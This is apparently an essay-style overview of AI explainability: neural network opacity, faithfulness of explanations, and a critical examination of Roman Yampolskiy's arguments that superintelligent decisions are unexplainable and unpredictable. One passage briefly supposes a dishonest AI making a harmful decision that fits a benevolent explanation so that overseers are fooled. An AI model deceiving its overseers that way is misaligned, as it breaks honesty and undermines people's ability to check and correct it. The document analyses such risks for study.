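# Whether Advanced AI Can Be Explained, and How Unexplainability Differs from Unpredictability

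## What it means to explain an AI system's decision

To explain an AI system's decision is to say why the system produced a particular output. Suppose a bank uses a neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples, to judge loan applications. Engineers train it on records that show each earlier customer's income, age and home address, and whether they repaid on time. The network then estimates a new applicant's risk, and the bank refuses the loan. If the applicant asks why, the bank may be unable to answer. Researchers disagree about whether this difficulty is temporary or permanent. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions of highly capable AI can never be explained in a way that is both fully accurate and understandable to people.

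An applicant who is refused wants to know whether the refusal rests on an error or on something unfair, and European law supports the demand for an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on one of its judgments, describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The Court ruled that those responsible for such an assessment must describe the procedure they actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data were used and how.

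According to the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, engineers need explanations for different reasons, to show that a system does what it should or to make it work better. He notes that developers are often the first to ask for explanations, even though they can usually see every number inside the system. Regulators want to check for discrimination. Safety researchers want to know what causes AI systems to fail, and Yampolskiy considers understanding what a system does, and why, essential to making it safe.

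### How a network turns an application into an answer

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, the neurons. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the standard description. A neuron receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function that works roughly as a threshold. The single number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

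activation = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights, b the bias and σ the threshold function.

A hypothetical neuron receives an applicant's income and debts, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its weight for income is 1.5, its weight for debt is −2, its bias is 0.1, and its threshold function turns any negative sum into zero. An applicant with income 0.8 and debts of 0.5 produces 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1, an activation of 0.3. If the debts rise to 0.7, the sum falls to −0.1, so the activation is zero and further debt makes no difference. An applicant with income 1.0 and the same debts of 0.7 would have an activation of 0.2, which more debt would still lower. The effect of debt therefore depends on income, even in a single neuron.

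The neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer processes the application itself, each later layer processes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the estimate of risk. Large networks have billions of weights, which no one sets by hand. Developers choose the arrangement of the neurons, the training data and the learning procedure. The procedure starts with initial weights, measures how far the network's outputs are from the known answers, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Developers then test the network on examples they kept out of training. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe networks of this kind as grown rather than built.

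In one sense, the bank's engineers therefore have access to everything. They can read each weight, repeat the calculation exactly, and change any number partway through to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move single atoms at will, but might still not understand the weather. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point about a glass of water. Weinberg says that a computer that followed every molecule would leave its owner with "a mountain of computer tape" and no way to find turbulence or temperature in it.

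Zednik gives two reasons why a network's weights do not adequately explain its decisions. First, the weights interact nonlinearly, as debt and income do in the invented neuron, so nobody can tell what effect one weight has without knowing the state of many others. Second, networks learn to represent abstract properties of their data, which do not correspond neatly to individual weights. A loan network might represent something like financial strain in a pattern spread over many neurons, and an engineer who wanted to know why it refused an applicant would learn more from that pattern than from any list of weights. Much of the evidence on unexplainability concerns the empirical question of whether researchers can find such patterns reliably. The European judges took a compatible view of the law, holding that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

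Older AI systems did not raise the problem in this form. An expert system, for example, applies rules that its developers write after interviewing specialists. Kingston's *X-MATE* describes one that Hewlett Packard's Knowledge Systems Centre built to assess mortgage applications for a large British building society. One rule classed applicants as high risk if they were about to become self-employed and expected a significant rise in salary, since the salary might fall short of expectations. Each rule that applied added to a risk score, and the total determined the advice. One could explain a refusal by listing the rules that had applied and the points each had added.

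MYCIN, an early medical expert system for diagnosing infections, could explain its reasoning on request. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could answer one of the program's questions with the command WHY, and the program would print the rule for which it needed the information. The command HOW displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. The doctor read a plain-English translation of the same rules that the program ran, so the explanation matched the computation by design.

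One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and can blacken permanent teeth. Clancey observed in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the program contained none of this reasoning, so it could cite the rule but could not justify it. He added that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct either. Explaining how a decision came about is therefore separate from defending it. The refused applicant probably wants both, but nobody can judge whether the bank's reason was a good one before knowing what it was.

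### Three things people call an explanation

Someone who asks the bank to explain its network may want to know why it refused this applicant, how it assesses applicants in general, or how training led it to assess them that way. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) connects the question about a single decision with methods that describe a model's outward behaviour near one input, and the question about the whole model with mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a trained network's internal computation. In practice, the two questions depend on each other. An applicant learns little from "Your debts were too high" without some idea of how the model treats debt in other cases.

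The question about training is easy to confuse with both. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training procedure itself is well understood, and beginners often have to program it in a first course. But Stein and Raidl argue that the course of a particular training run is hard to understand, because the final weights depend sensitively on the initial ones and on the training data, and because the procedure updates the weights through feedback. Without these properties the network would no longer learn in the same way, so they suspect that some of this opacity cannot be removed. Even if they are right, it does not follow that the decision to refuse the applicant is unexplainable. The weights are fixed once training ends, and an engineer could in principle work out how they turn an application into a refusal without knowing how training produced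 them.

### Faithfulness and comprehensibility

The dispute is mainly about two demands that people make of an explanation. It should be faithful, meaning that it matches the process that actually produced the output, and it should be comprehensible to the people who receive it.

An account of a decision can be comprehensible or faithful without being both. Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "We refused you because your debts are high for your income," when the network's estimate in fact depended on the applicant's postcode and would have been the same with no debts. Anybody can follow that account, but it is unfaithful. If the bank instead sends a printout of every weight and activation in the calculation, the account is complete and accurate, but it doesn't help the applicant understand the decision. The printout is a copy of the system, which is why an explanation, in the sense used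 here, has to be simpler than the system it explains.

Researchers more often contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying interpretation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no cue to distrust it. Plausibility also differs from comprehensibility, since people can understand an account without believing it or be convinced by one they only half follow.

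Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. A short list of rules might give the same answer as the loan network on every application but reach it by different steps. Matching outputs may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the result, and the European judges suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have altered the outcome. A safety researcher has reason to want the stronger form, because two procedures that agree on every case tried so far can give different outputs on a new one.

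Testing for the stronger form is hard because nobody has a complete description of the network's reasoning to compare an explanation with. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed measure of faithfulness for the explanations that language models give of their own answers, and little has changed since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a set of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. To interpret a report that a method gives "faithful" explanations, readers therefore need to know which test was used.

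### Opacity that can be lifted and opacity that cannot

When people cannot explain a system's decisions, they call it opaque, or a black box. Opacity has different causes, which call for different remedies. In her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes. Companies and states may keep their systems secret. The people affected may lack the technical training to read code. Or the opacity may come from the scale and character of machine learning, which fits its calculations to huge numbers of examples, whether or not a human could follow them.

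The Dun & Bradstreet case is partly about secrecy, which disclosure can remedy. A firm that claims trade secrets must now show the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Education, or an expert who can translate, helps when the obstacle is a lack of training. Neither remedy does much about the third cause, because the bank's own engineers face it too, even with full access and thorough training.

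Opinions diverge on how far that last kind of opacity reaches. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes systems whose workings the analysts do not know from systems whose workings they cannot know even after their best efforts, and calls the second condition "deep opacity". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that virtually every system trained on a large dataset is already opaque in principle in core respects, to developers as well as users. One reason it gives is that such systems form their own models of the patterns in their data. That inference seems hasty, since physiologists have worked out how the human heart pumps even though nobody designed it.

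Most of this literature uses definitions from Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science before the present wave of neural networks. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to that person if knowing them all is impossible "given the nature of X", where X is the person. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person. The loan network can be opaque to the applicant and less so to an engineer, and what is opaque to the engineer today may not be next year. But no training or disclosure would remove essential opacity, and it would hold for any being with the same abilities.

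Whether a system is opaque depends largely on which of its elements count as relevant. Humphreys thought most scientific simulations were essentially opaque, because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to check every step in practice. If every multiplication counts, any large neural network is opaque too, but so is a pocket calculator that runs for long enough, which makes the result uninteresting. But Humphreys also remarks that a step in a mathematical proof may be essential for one reader and too trivial to mention for another. *Grounds for trust* (2019) requires only that a person be able to access and survey the steps of a justification. Zednik counts an element as relevant if a person can cite it to explain an output or some other part of the process, and for many people that will be a high-level representation rather than a weight. On his reading, what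 is impossible to know also depends on time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can reduce it, though some systems may stay opaque even under the best methods.

In later work on neural networks, Humphreys shifted his attention from the number of steps to the representations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that he and Ramón Alvarado asked whether some representations might be "permanently unknowable" because they have no counterpart among familiar concepts. This worry is more serious than the length of the calculation, because a summary can shorten a long calculation but has to use concepts that its reader has or can acquire.

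The question is whether advanced AI is opaque in this essential sense, leaving aside trivial steps. It would be if some of its decisions depended on things that no human could understand without leaving out part of what produced the decision, even with full access, unlimited training and the best tools.

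## The argument that some decisions of advanced AI can never be explained

Yampolskiy believes that some decisions of advanced AI can never be explained. In his 2019 paper, he defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He defines a related concept, incomprehensibility, as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

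The claim covers some decisions, chiefly those of a superintelligence (a system smarter than any person) acting in novel and unrestricted domains. He grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is both explainable and comprehensible, and he expects a spectrum of systems between that and the unexplainable extreme. He thinks the limit applies beyond neural networks, because any superintelligence would make decisions of comparable complexity. He also extends it to people, who explain poorly how they recognise a face. He nevertheless claims that some decisions "will never be explainable, even in principle".

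Yampolskiy also warns that people who grow used to accepting unexplained answers would not notice when the answers became wrong or manipulative. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he made both claims part of a larger case that people cannot fully control a superintelligence. Together they form one of fifteen strands of evidence he takes from AI safety research. Another is his argument that nobody can precisely predict what a smarter system will do.

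Routledge published his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* in 2024, with the two claims in its third chapter. Their wording has become looser over time. The publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, drops the word "some" and states that AI cannot explain what it has decided, or that people are not smart enough to understand the explanation. In April 2026 he told the podcast Triggernometry (2026) that "we don't know how it works" and that people do not fully comprehend the explanations they get. That describes present ignorance, which better research might overcome. In September the host of another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), described his view more cautiously, saying that explainability may be impossible. The case for a permanent limit still rests on the 2019 paper, which contains four main arguments.

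### Leaving 98 features out

Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage lender whose neural network uses a hundred features of each applicant to approve or reject a loan. A list of every feature and weight would only copy the model, so the lender may instead name the one or two most important features. That explanation is easy to follow, but he considers it inaccurate because the other 98 features also contributed, and the decision might have been different if the network had used only the top two.

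Whether the features left out of an explanation could have changed the decision depends on how many points they can add or subtract. Suppose a lender's model adds up points from 100 features and approves anyone who reaches 50. One applicant gets 70 points for her income and repayment record together, and the other 98 features can subtract at most 15 points in total, so her score cannot fall below 55. The lender can tell her, "We approved you because of your income and your repayment record, and nothing else in your application could have changed that." This is exactly true, although it leaves out 98 features. The explanation would fail if she had asked about her score, which those features did affect. For the decision, the two features are what researchers call a sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are.

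A second applicant gets only 55 points for the same two features. Each of the other 98 either leaves his score unchanged or takes off 0.15 points, so together they can take off at most 14.7. Twenty of them count against him, so he ends with 52 points and the lender approves him. This time the two features don't guarantee approval, since the others could have lowered his score to 40.3. He can lose up to 5 points, or 33 deductions, and still be approved, so guaranteeing approval would require listing at least 65 features that did *not* count against him, plus the original two, for a total of 67. Hardly anyone would find such a list illuminating, and a shorter one would leave open whether he had qualified.

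So the loan example works for the second applicant and fails for the first, even though the model and the number of features are the same. The share of features that an explanation omits is a poor guide to how much of the decision it leaves unexplained. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) makes the related formal point that explanations of a model's behaviour in one region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model and still be accurate in that region.

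This method is harder to apply to a neural network than to a table of points. The lender knew the worst combined effect of the 98 features because their separate effects added up. In a network the features interact, and 98 features with two possible values each have about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations, far too many to try one by one. A sufficient reason may therefore exist but take too much computation to find.

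Yampolskiy conceded part of this in an interview with Lucas Perry, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). Perry objected that adults often compress a decision into a sentence that a child understands. Yampolskiy replied that such a sentence loses information, though between two nearly equal agents it might omit only one unimportant variable. He said the explanation covers less of the decision as the gap in intelligence grows, but he gave no way to measure how much it covers.

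### Most strings cannot be shortened

In the 2019 paper, Yampolskiy argues that the loss is unavoidable by treating explanation as data compression. The model and its input fully determine a decision, and together they can be written as one long number. An explanation has to be shorter than that number but keep all the information relevant to the decision, so it would have to be a lossless compression, like a zip file from which a computer can restore the original exactly. But no method can losslessly shorten every string of digits, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no such explanation.

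The mathematics is sound, and a little counting proves it. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different strings of 20 bits, a bit being a 0 or a 1. Anyone who wants to shorten such a string by 10 bits or more has to replace it with a string of at most 10 bits, and there are only 2,047 of those, counting the empty one. Each short string can stand for only one long string, or nobody could tell which original to restore. At most 2,047 of the 1,048,576 strings can therefore be shortened that much, which is just under 1 in 512. The proportion is about the same for strings of any greater length n:

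(2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰) / 2ⁿ = (2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1) / 2ⁿ < 1/512

This argument is hard to apply to decisions, partly because it is about compressing the whole model. An explanation from which a reader could restore every weight would contain much more than the reason for one decision. The approved applicant with 70 points received everything relevant to her approval, but she could not have reconstructed the lender's model from it.

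The counting argument also covers all possible strings, nearly all of which have no pattern. It does not establish whether a trained network's decisions lack one too. For example, a system might compute the parity of 20 bits, answering yes if an odd number of them are 1. Someone who saw only the table of its answers, which has 1,048,576 rows, might take it for noise, but one short sentence describes the table exactly.

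Flipping any one of the 20 bits changes their parity, so an explanation cannot omit any of them. In this respect, parity is harder to explain than the decision about the loan applicant with 55 points. It is still perfectly comprehensible because the bits combine in a simple way. The difficulty of explaining a decision therefore depends more on whether its factors combine in a pattern than on how many there are.

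A rule that a child could apply can also be very hard for some neural networks to learn. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, mentions that parity (whether a count is odd or even) is exponentially difficult to learn for networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between input and output.

The "no free lunch" theorems, described in the same survey, give a general reason to think that successful networks do not make patternless decisions. According to these theorems, all learning algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. An algorithm can do better than others only on problems with structure it can exploit. If repayment were as random as coin tosses, training a network on past customers would not help a bank predict which new ones will repay. A network that predicts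 well on applications outside its training data must have learned some regularity.

This doesn't show that the regularity is simple or that people could find it. A network may combine a few broad patterns with many memorised exceptions, and an explanation would have to cover both. A short description can also be hard to discover or understand. A short program can print the digits of π indefinitely, but a person who saw a million digits from somewhere in the middle would probably never guess where they came from. Yampolskiy himself cites Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado for the point that the amount of information in a string differs from the difficulty of understanding it. That point weakens the compression argument, which is only about length, but it also gives him another way to reach his conclusion, since some decisions could follow short rules that no human would ever understand.

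He also anticipates the reply that an AI could restrict itself to decisions it knows to be explainable. He answers that such a system would not be making the best decisions, and that this might itself be unsafe. This is right wherever the best decision has no good explanation, but the dispute is about how often that happens. A hospital might also prefer slightly worse recommendations that it can check.

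### The gap in intelligence

Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult human to be similar to or larger than the gap between an adult and a child. People would then receive explanations that are oversimplified, irrelevant, or accurate but too hard for them to understand. He compares this to how adults answer a child who asks where babies come from. A five-year-old may hear that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join in the mother's tummy, and a younger child may hear that the stork brings them. Adults give these answers, he writes, because the child would not understand a talk about DNA and fertilisation.

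The story of the stork is false, but the story of the seed and the egg is roughly true. It leaves out nearly everything a biologist knows, yet a child can correctly infer from it that a baby needs both a father and a mother. The child may also grow up to study biology. In his 2026 interviews, Yampolskiy tends to compare people with squirrels, which have no concept of guns or traps. This comparison suits a permanent limit better, because a squirrel can never learn how a gun works. But squirrels have no language in which anyone could teach them. The comparison only works if people lack some faculty that is as important to understanding a superintelligence as language is to understanding people. Perhaps they do, but an analogy can't establish that.

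To support a limit on what people can understand, Yampolskiy notes that universities select students by tests because some subjects demand more ability than others. Prospective mathematics students average 163 on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, the American test for postgraduate admission, and prospective history students average 148. He predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. The test scores do show differences between groups, but these reflect training and interest as well as ability, and he allows that the order may reverse on the verbal part. The figure of 250 is less well supported, because an IQ compares a person's performance with that of other people, and no accepted procedure assigns one to a concept.

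Yampolskiy also argues from the limits of human memory. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. If a decision depends on a million variables at once, he told the Future of Life Institute, a person "simply cannot fit" it into their thinking. This argument depends on the variables having to be considered together. A person can find the parity of a million bits, for example, by going through them one at a time and remembering only whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, which takes a single bit of memory. The method works because the problem breaks into steps that require little information from one another. If everything in a decision interacts with everything else, breaking it up may not help. Yampolskiy accepts in the interview that people do better with notes, computers and specialised AI tools, but he thinks a large gap would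 remain.

He had made a related argument in earlier work, based on the number of states a mind can be in. A human mind has finitely many states and some possible minds have more, so a human mind cannot contain a full picture of those minds. That is correct if understanding a system means having a separate mental state for each of its states, but ordinary understanding does not require this. For example, a calculator that adds two 20-digit numbers can receive about 10⁴⁰ pairs of inputs, far more than anyone could go through, yet schoolchildren understand the addition it performs.

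The most mathematical version of the argument compares people and superintelligent systems to different classes of automata, idealised computing machines that theorists rank by what they can recognise. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can track whether a count is odd or even, which takes two states. It cannot check whether the brackets match in a text of unlimited length, because it would have to store how many are still open, and that number can exceed any fixed number of states. A machine with an unlimited stack of notes, but able to read only the top one, can match brackets but fails at other tasks. A Turing machine, which can read and write anywhere on an unlimited tape, is more powerful still. Yampolskiy suggests that people will fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations much as a finite automaton fails to match brackets.

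Strictly speaking, the theorems do not apply, because they concern inputs of unlimited length. A finite automaton with enough states can match brackets nested to any fixed depth. Real AI systems and people both have finite memory. With unlimited paper and time, either could do whatever a Turing machine can. He acknowledges this in the 2019 paper, saying that people are in a different class in practice "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are" in the same one.

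He made the concession more openly in June 2026, in *Roman Yampolskiy*, an interview with the cosmologist Brian Keating on the podcast Into the Impossible. Keating raised the physicist David Deutsch's view that humans are "universal explainers", with an unlimited capacity to create knowledge. Yampolskiy answered that an average person with pencil, paper and infinite time could probably figure out everything, but that nobody has infinite time. He added that belonging to the same class of automata "means nothing" for safety, and gave the example of a billion-page mathematical proof, which no human could verify.

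The example is fair. Reading a billion-page proof at a page a minute, without sleep, would take 1,900 years. A million people could share the work and finish in about 17 hours each, but none of them would then understand the proof. Still, this is a weaker claim than the one in the 2019 paper, that some decisions are unexplainable "even in principle". A billion-page proof is explainable in principle and only too long. The same result may also have a shorter proof.

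The difference in concepts that worried Humphreys and Alvarado would make the gap permanent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien" if they play a causal part in a model's computation but are fundamentally incomprehensible to humans. If a superintelligence's decisions depended on many alien concepts, extra time and paper would not help humans understand them. Yampolskiy assumes that its decisions would depend on such concepts, but neither the example of the children nor that of the automata gives independent evidence for this.

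### Decisions as theorems

The remaining argument uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program could list, cannot prove some true statements about the natural numbers. Yampolskiy proposes to match each decision of an AI with a mathematical conjecture, and each explanation of a decision with a proof of the matching conjecture. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

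He adds that he does not claim the matching preserves "semantics of the subject", that is, the meaning of the decision. This concession defeats the argument, because the unprovability of a statement matters only if a proof of it would explain the decision it is matched with. One could number the bank's decisions and some conjectures, and pair the refusal of Mrs Smith's loan with an unprovable statement about whole numbers, but nothing about the refusal would follow from the pairing.

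If the matching does preserve meaning, Gödel's theorem is no longer an obstacle. The decision then corresponds to a statement such as "this network, given this application, outputs a refusal". A network reaches its output after finitely many multiplications, additions and comparisons, so writing them all out, along with any random numbers the system used, proves the statement. True statements about calculations that finish are always provable in ordinary arithmetic, and an AI that never finished its calculation would never reach a decision. Turing's halting problem is a related result, which shows that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Yampolskiy likewise told Keating that this result was unimportant for his case, because developers can choose to build programs that do stop.

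An execution trace is the full record of a calculation. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the trace, or something equivalent, as the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision, on the principle "I did it, because of how I did it". An accurate explanation therefore always exists. For a large network it would be an enormous list of arithmetic, so it does not refute unexplainability, the claim that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible. But the remaining question is whether an accurate explanation can be short and clear enough to understand, and Gödel's theorem does not help answer it.

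One problem is that Yampolskiy uses "explanation" in another sense here. He writes that an explanation of a decision is ideally a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. That proof would justify the move, but it might not be the reason the program made it. The program might have given up the queen because its network rated the resulting position highly, without finding the checkmate.

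Gödel's theorem has some bearing on justification. An AI might bet on a conjecture that is true but unprovable from the accepted axioms of mathematics. No proof from those axioms would show that the bet was right, but there may still be a good explanation of why the AI placed it. For instance, it may have checked the first billion cases and found no exception.

The most pointed published criticism of these arguments comes from a paper Yampolskiy co-wrote with Brcic. Their table of impossibility results lists both unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven. They note that both claims rest on treating explanations as proofs, that the 2019 paper does not specify what accuracy is measured against, and that it defines understanding only vaguely, as checking a proof. They accept as proven a theorem by Charlesworth, which the 2019 paper also cites. It rules out self-comprehension in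 a strict sense, where comprehending a system means being able to produce correct proofs about it. Yampolskiy had inferred that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself. But a system that cannot prove everything about itself might still explain one of its decisions correctly, and someone else might explain that decision from outside.

The same paper gives a replacement argument that does not depend on Gödel. Any explanation short of the full trace is one of several simpler accounts that fit the same decision, and a person who sees only the decision and the explanation cannot tell which account is true. A dishonest system could exploit this by making a harmful decision that also fits a benevolent explanation. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, but the reasoning holds for someone who has no other evidence. An engineer who can inspect the network and alter its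 parts has more evidence, and may be able to reject an account that fits the output but not the computation.

Yampolskiy does not think that losing any single argument would damage his case. When Keating asked about another theorem from logic, Yampolskiy replied that he had collected some fifty impossibility results and that none of them was crucial. That may be a reasonable defence of his broad case about control, but it is a weaker defence of unexplainability. Without the proof from Gödel, that claim rests only on how much is lost when an explanation is simplified and how much people can understand.

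### How steep the trade-off is

Yampolskiy concludes that accuracy and comprehensibility form a "conjugate pair", in which more of one always means less of the other, and that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and comprehensible. The parity rule is a counterexample unless it counts as trivial, and it would be odd to call a sentence trivial when it replaces a table of a million rows.

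The counting argument does support a more modest claim about one-page explanations. There are 2^1,048,576 possible rules that give a yes or no answer to every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts about an applicant, a number with about 316,000 digits. A page of 3,000 characters, chosen from 100 symbols, can be filled in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ ways, a number with only 6,001 digits. Hardly any of these rules can therefore be stated exactly on one page, so a one-page account of almost any of them must give the wrong answer for some applicants. Dense code could fit any of the rules into 53 pages, but the result would be the table of answers in another form, and reading it would not amount to understanding the rule.

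Any explanation of a rule drawn at random must trade accuracy against simplicity, however cleverly it is written. But bankers do not want such rules, and training does not produce them. In the physicists' example of a conjugate pair, the position and momentum of a particle, the product of the two uncertainties can never fall below a known constant. Yampolskiy's pair has no such constant. A two-feature explanation loses no accuracy for the applicant with 70 points, the applicant with 55 needs 67 features, and under a random rule an applicant might need nearly all of the facts and still see no reason in them. None of the four arguments shows which of these cases a superintelligence's decisions would resemble.

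## How being unexplainable differs from being unpredictable or uncontrollable

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), completed three weeks before his paper on unexplainability, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He describes this limit as related to unexplainability but not the same. In a footnote to the later paper, he also distinguishes the two and refers readers to the earlier paper for details, but it contains none.

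A customer whose loan application was refused by a bank's neural network wants an explanation, meaning the reason for a past decision. The bank's treasurer wants a prediction of what share of next month's applicants the network will approve, so that she can set aside enough money for new loans. She can estimate that share from past months without knowing why the network approves anyone. A regulator who wants the network to stop penalising applicants from certain postcodes wants control, meaning the ability to change the network's decisions. Any of these people could get what they want while the others do not.

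### The argument that nobody can predict a smarter system

Yampolskiy gives a proof by contradiction that no person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If someone could, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes Vinge's account and applies the lesson to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers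 therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that played better than they did.

A companion article, *Vinge's Principle*, restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to predictions that people make without a machine's help. Yampolskiy's proof needs both restrictions but has neither. If someone asks a superintelligence for the product of 17 and 23, and it is trying to answer correctly, it will say 391. A person can predict this by working out the only right answer herself.

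The restriction on machines matters even more. A weak chess player can set up a position on her laptop, let a copy of the engine choose a move, and write the move down before the original plays it. If the copy has the same settings, computing time and random numbers, her prediction will be exact. She can make all the engine's moves this way, but she is no better at chess. Making the same decisions as a superintelligence likewise shows that a person is equally smart only if the person works them out unaided.

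Even then, there is a contradiction only if she can predict every decision. Someone who predicted 99 decisions out of 100 might still be far less capable than the AI, because the one they missed might be the brilliant one. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy add that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to use. They also ask how much predictability would be enough, which can't be determined from the proof.

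Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observer's beliefs change when she sees what the system does. As a rule of thumb, he expects the surprise to grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence. The multiplication example is an exception, since a more intelligent system gives the right answer more reliably. He also quotes a passage describing the opposite exception, in which an AI less competent than a human overall could still surprise people by searching among options that humans handle badly. Unpredictability therefore depends on the task and the observer's knowledge as well as the gap in intelligence.

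### Sure of the result but not of the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described the other half of Vinge's idea in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot tell at any junction whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. He can still confidently predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows that his friend wants to go there and drives well enough to do it.

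Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. In the Elo system, which ranks players by their results, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Such a lead is realistic, since engines on ordinary computers are now "vastly stronger than all human players", according to *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of slides from the University at Buffalo.

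Uncertainty can be measured in bits, with the formula H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Suppose an observer thinks that four moves are equally likely. Her uncertainty about the move is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the stronger player wins with probability 0.99, and the uncertainty about the result is only

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

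If the stronger player's expected score falls 0.01 short of a full point only because of draws, the uncertainty about the game's result is about 0.14 bits. If that player has four equally likely candidate moves on each of 40 turns, the uncertainty about the player's choices adds up to 80 bits, but the result remains nearly certain.

The observer cannot derive her confidence in the result from her guesses about the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities she assigns to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. She expects the same moves from both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If a move she thought unlikely comes from Deep Blue, she concludes that it has probably found something she missed, but if it comes from RandomBlue, she concludes that it is probably a blunder.

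The Buffalo slides also suggest that predicting an engine's moves is a matter of degree. One of their measures of human play is how often a player chooses the engine's top-ranked move. A player who tries to predict the engine by looking for the best move will succeed about as often.

A system does not need great intelligence for its results to be predictable when its actions are not. A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Engineers understand thermostats completely, so people can understand a system and still be unable to predict its actions.

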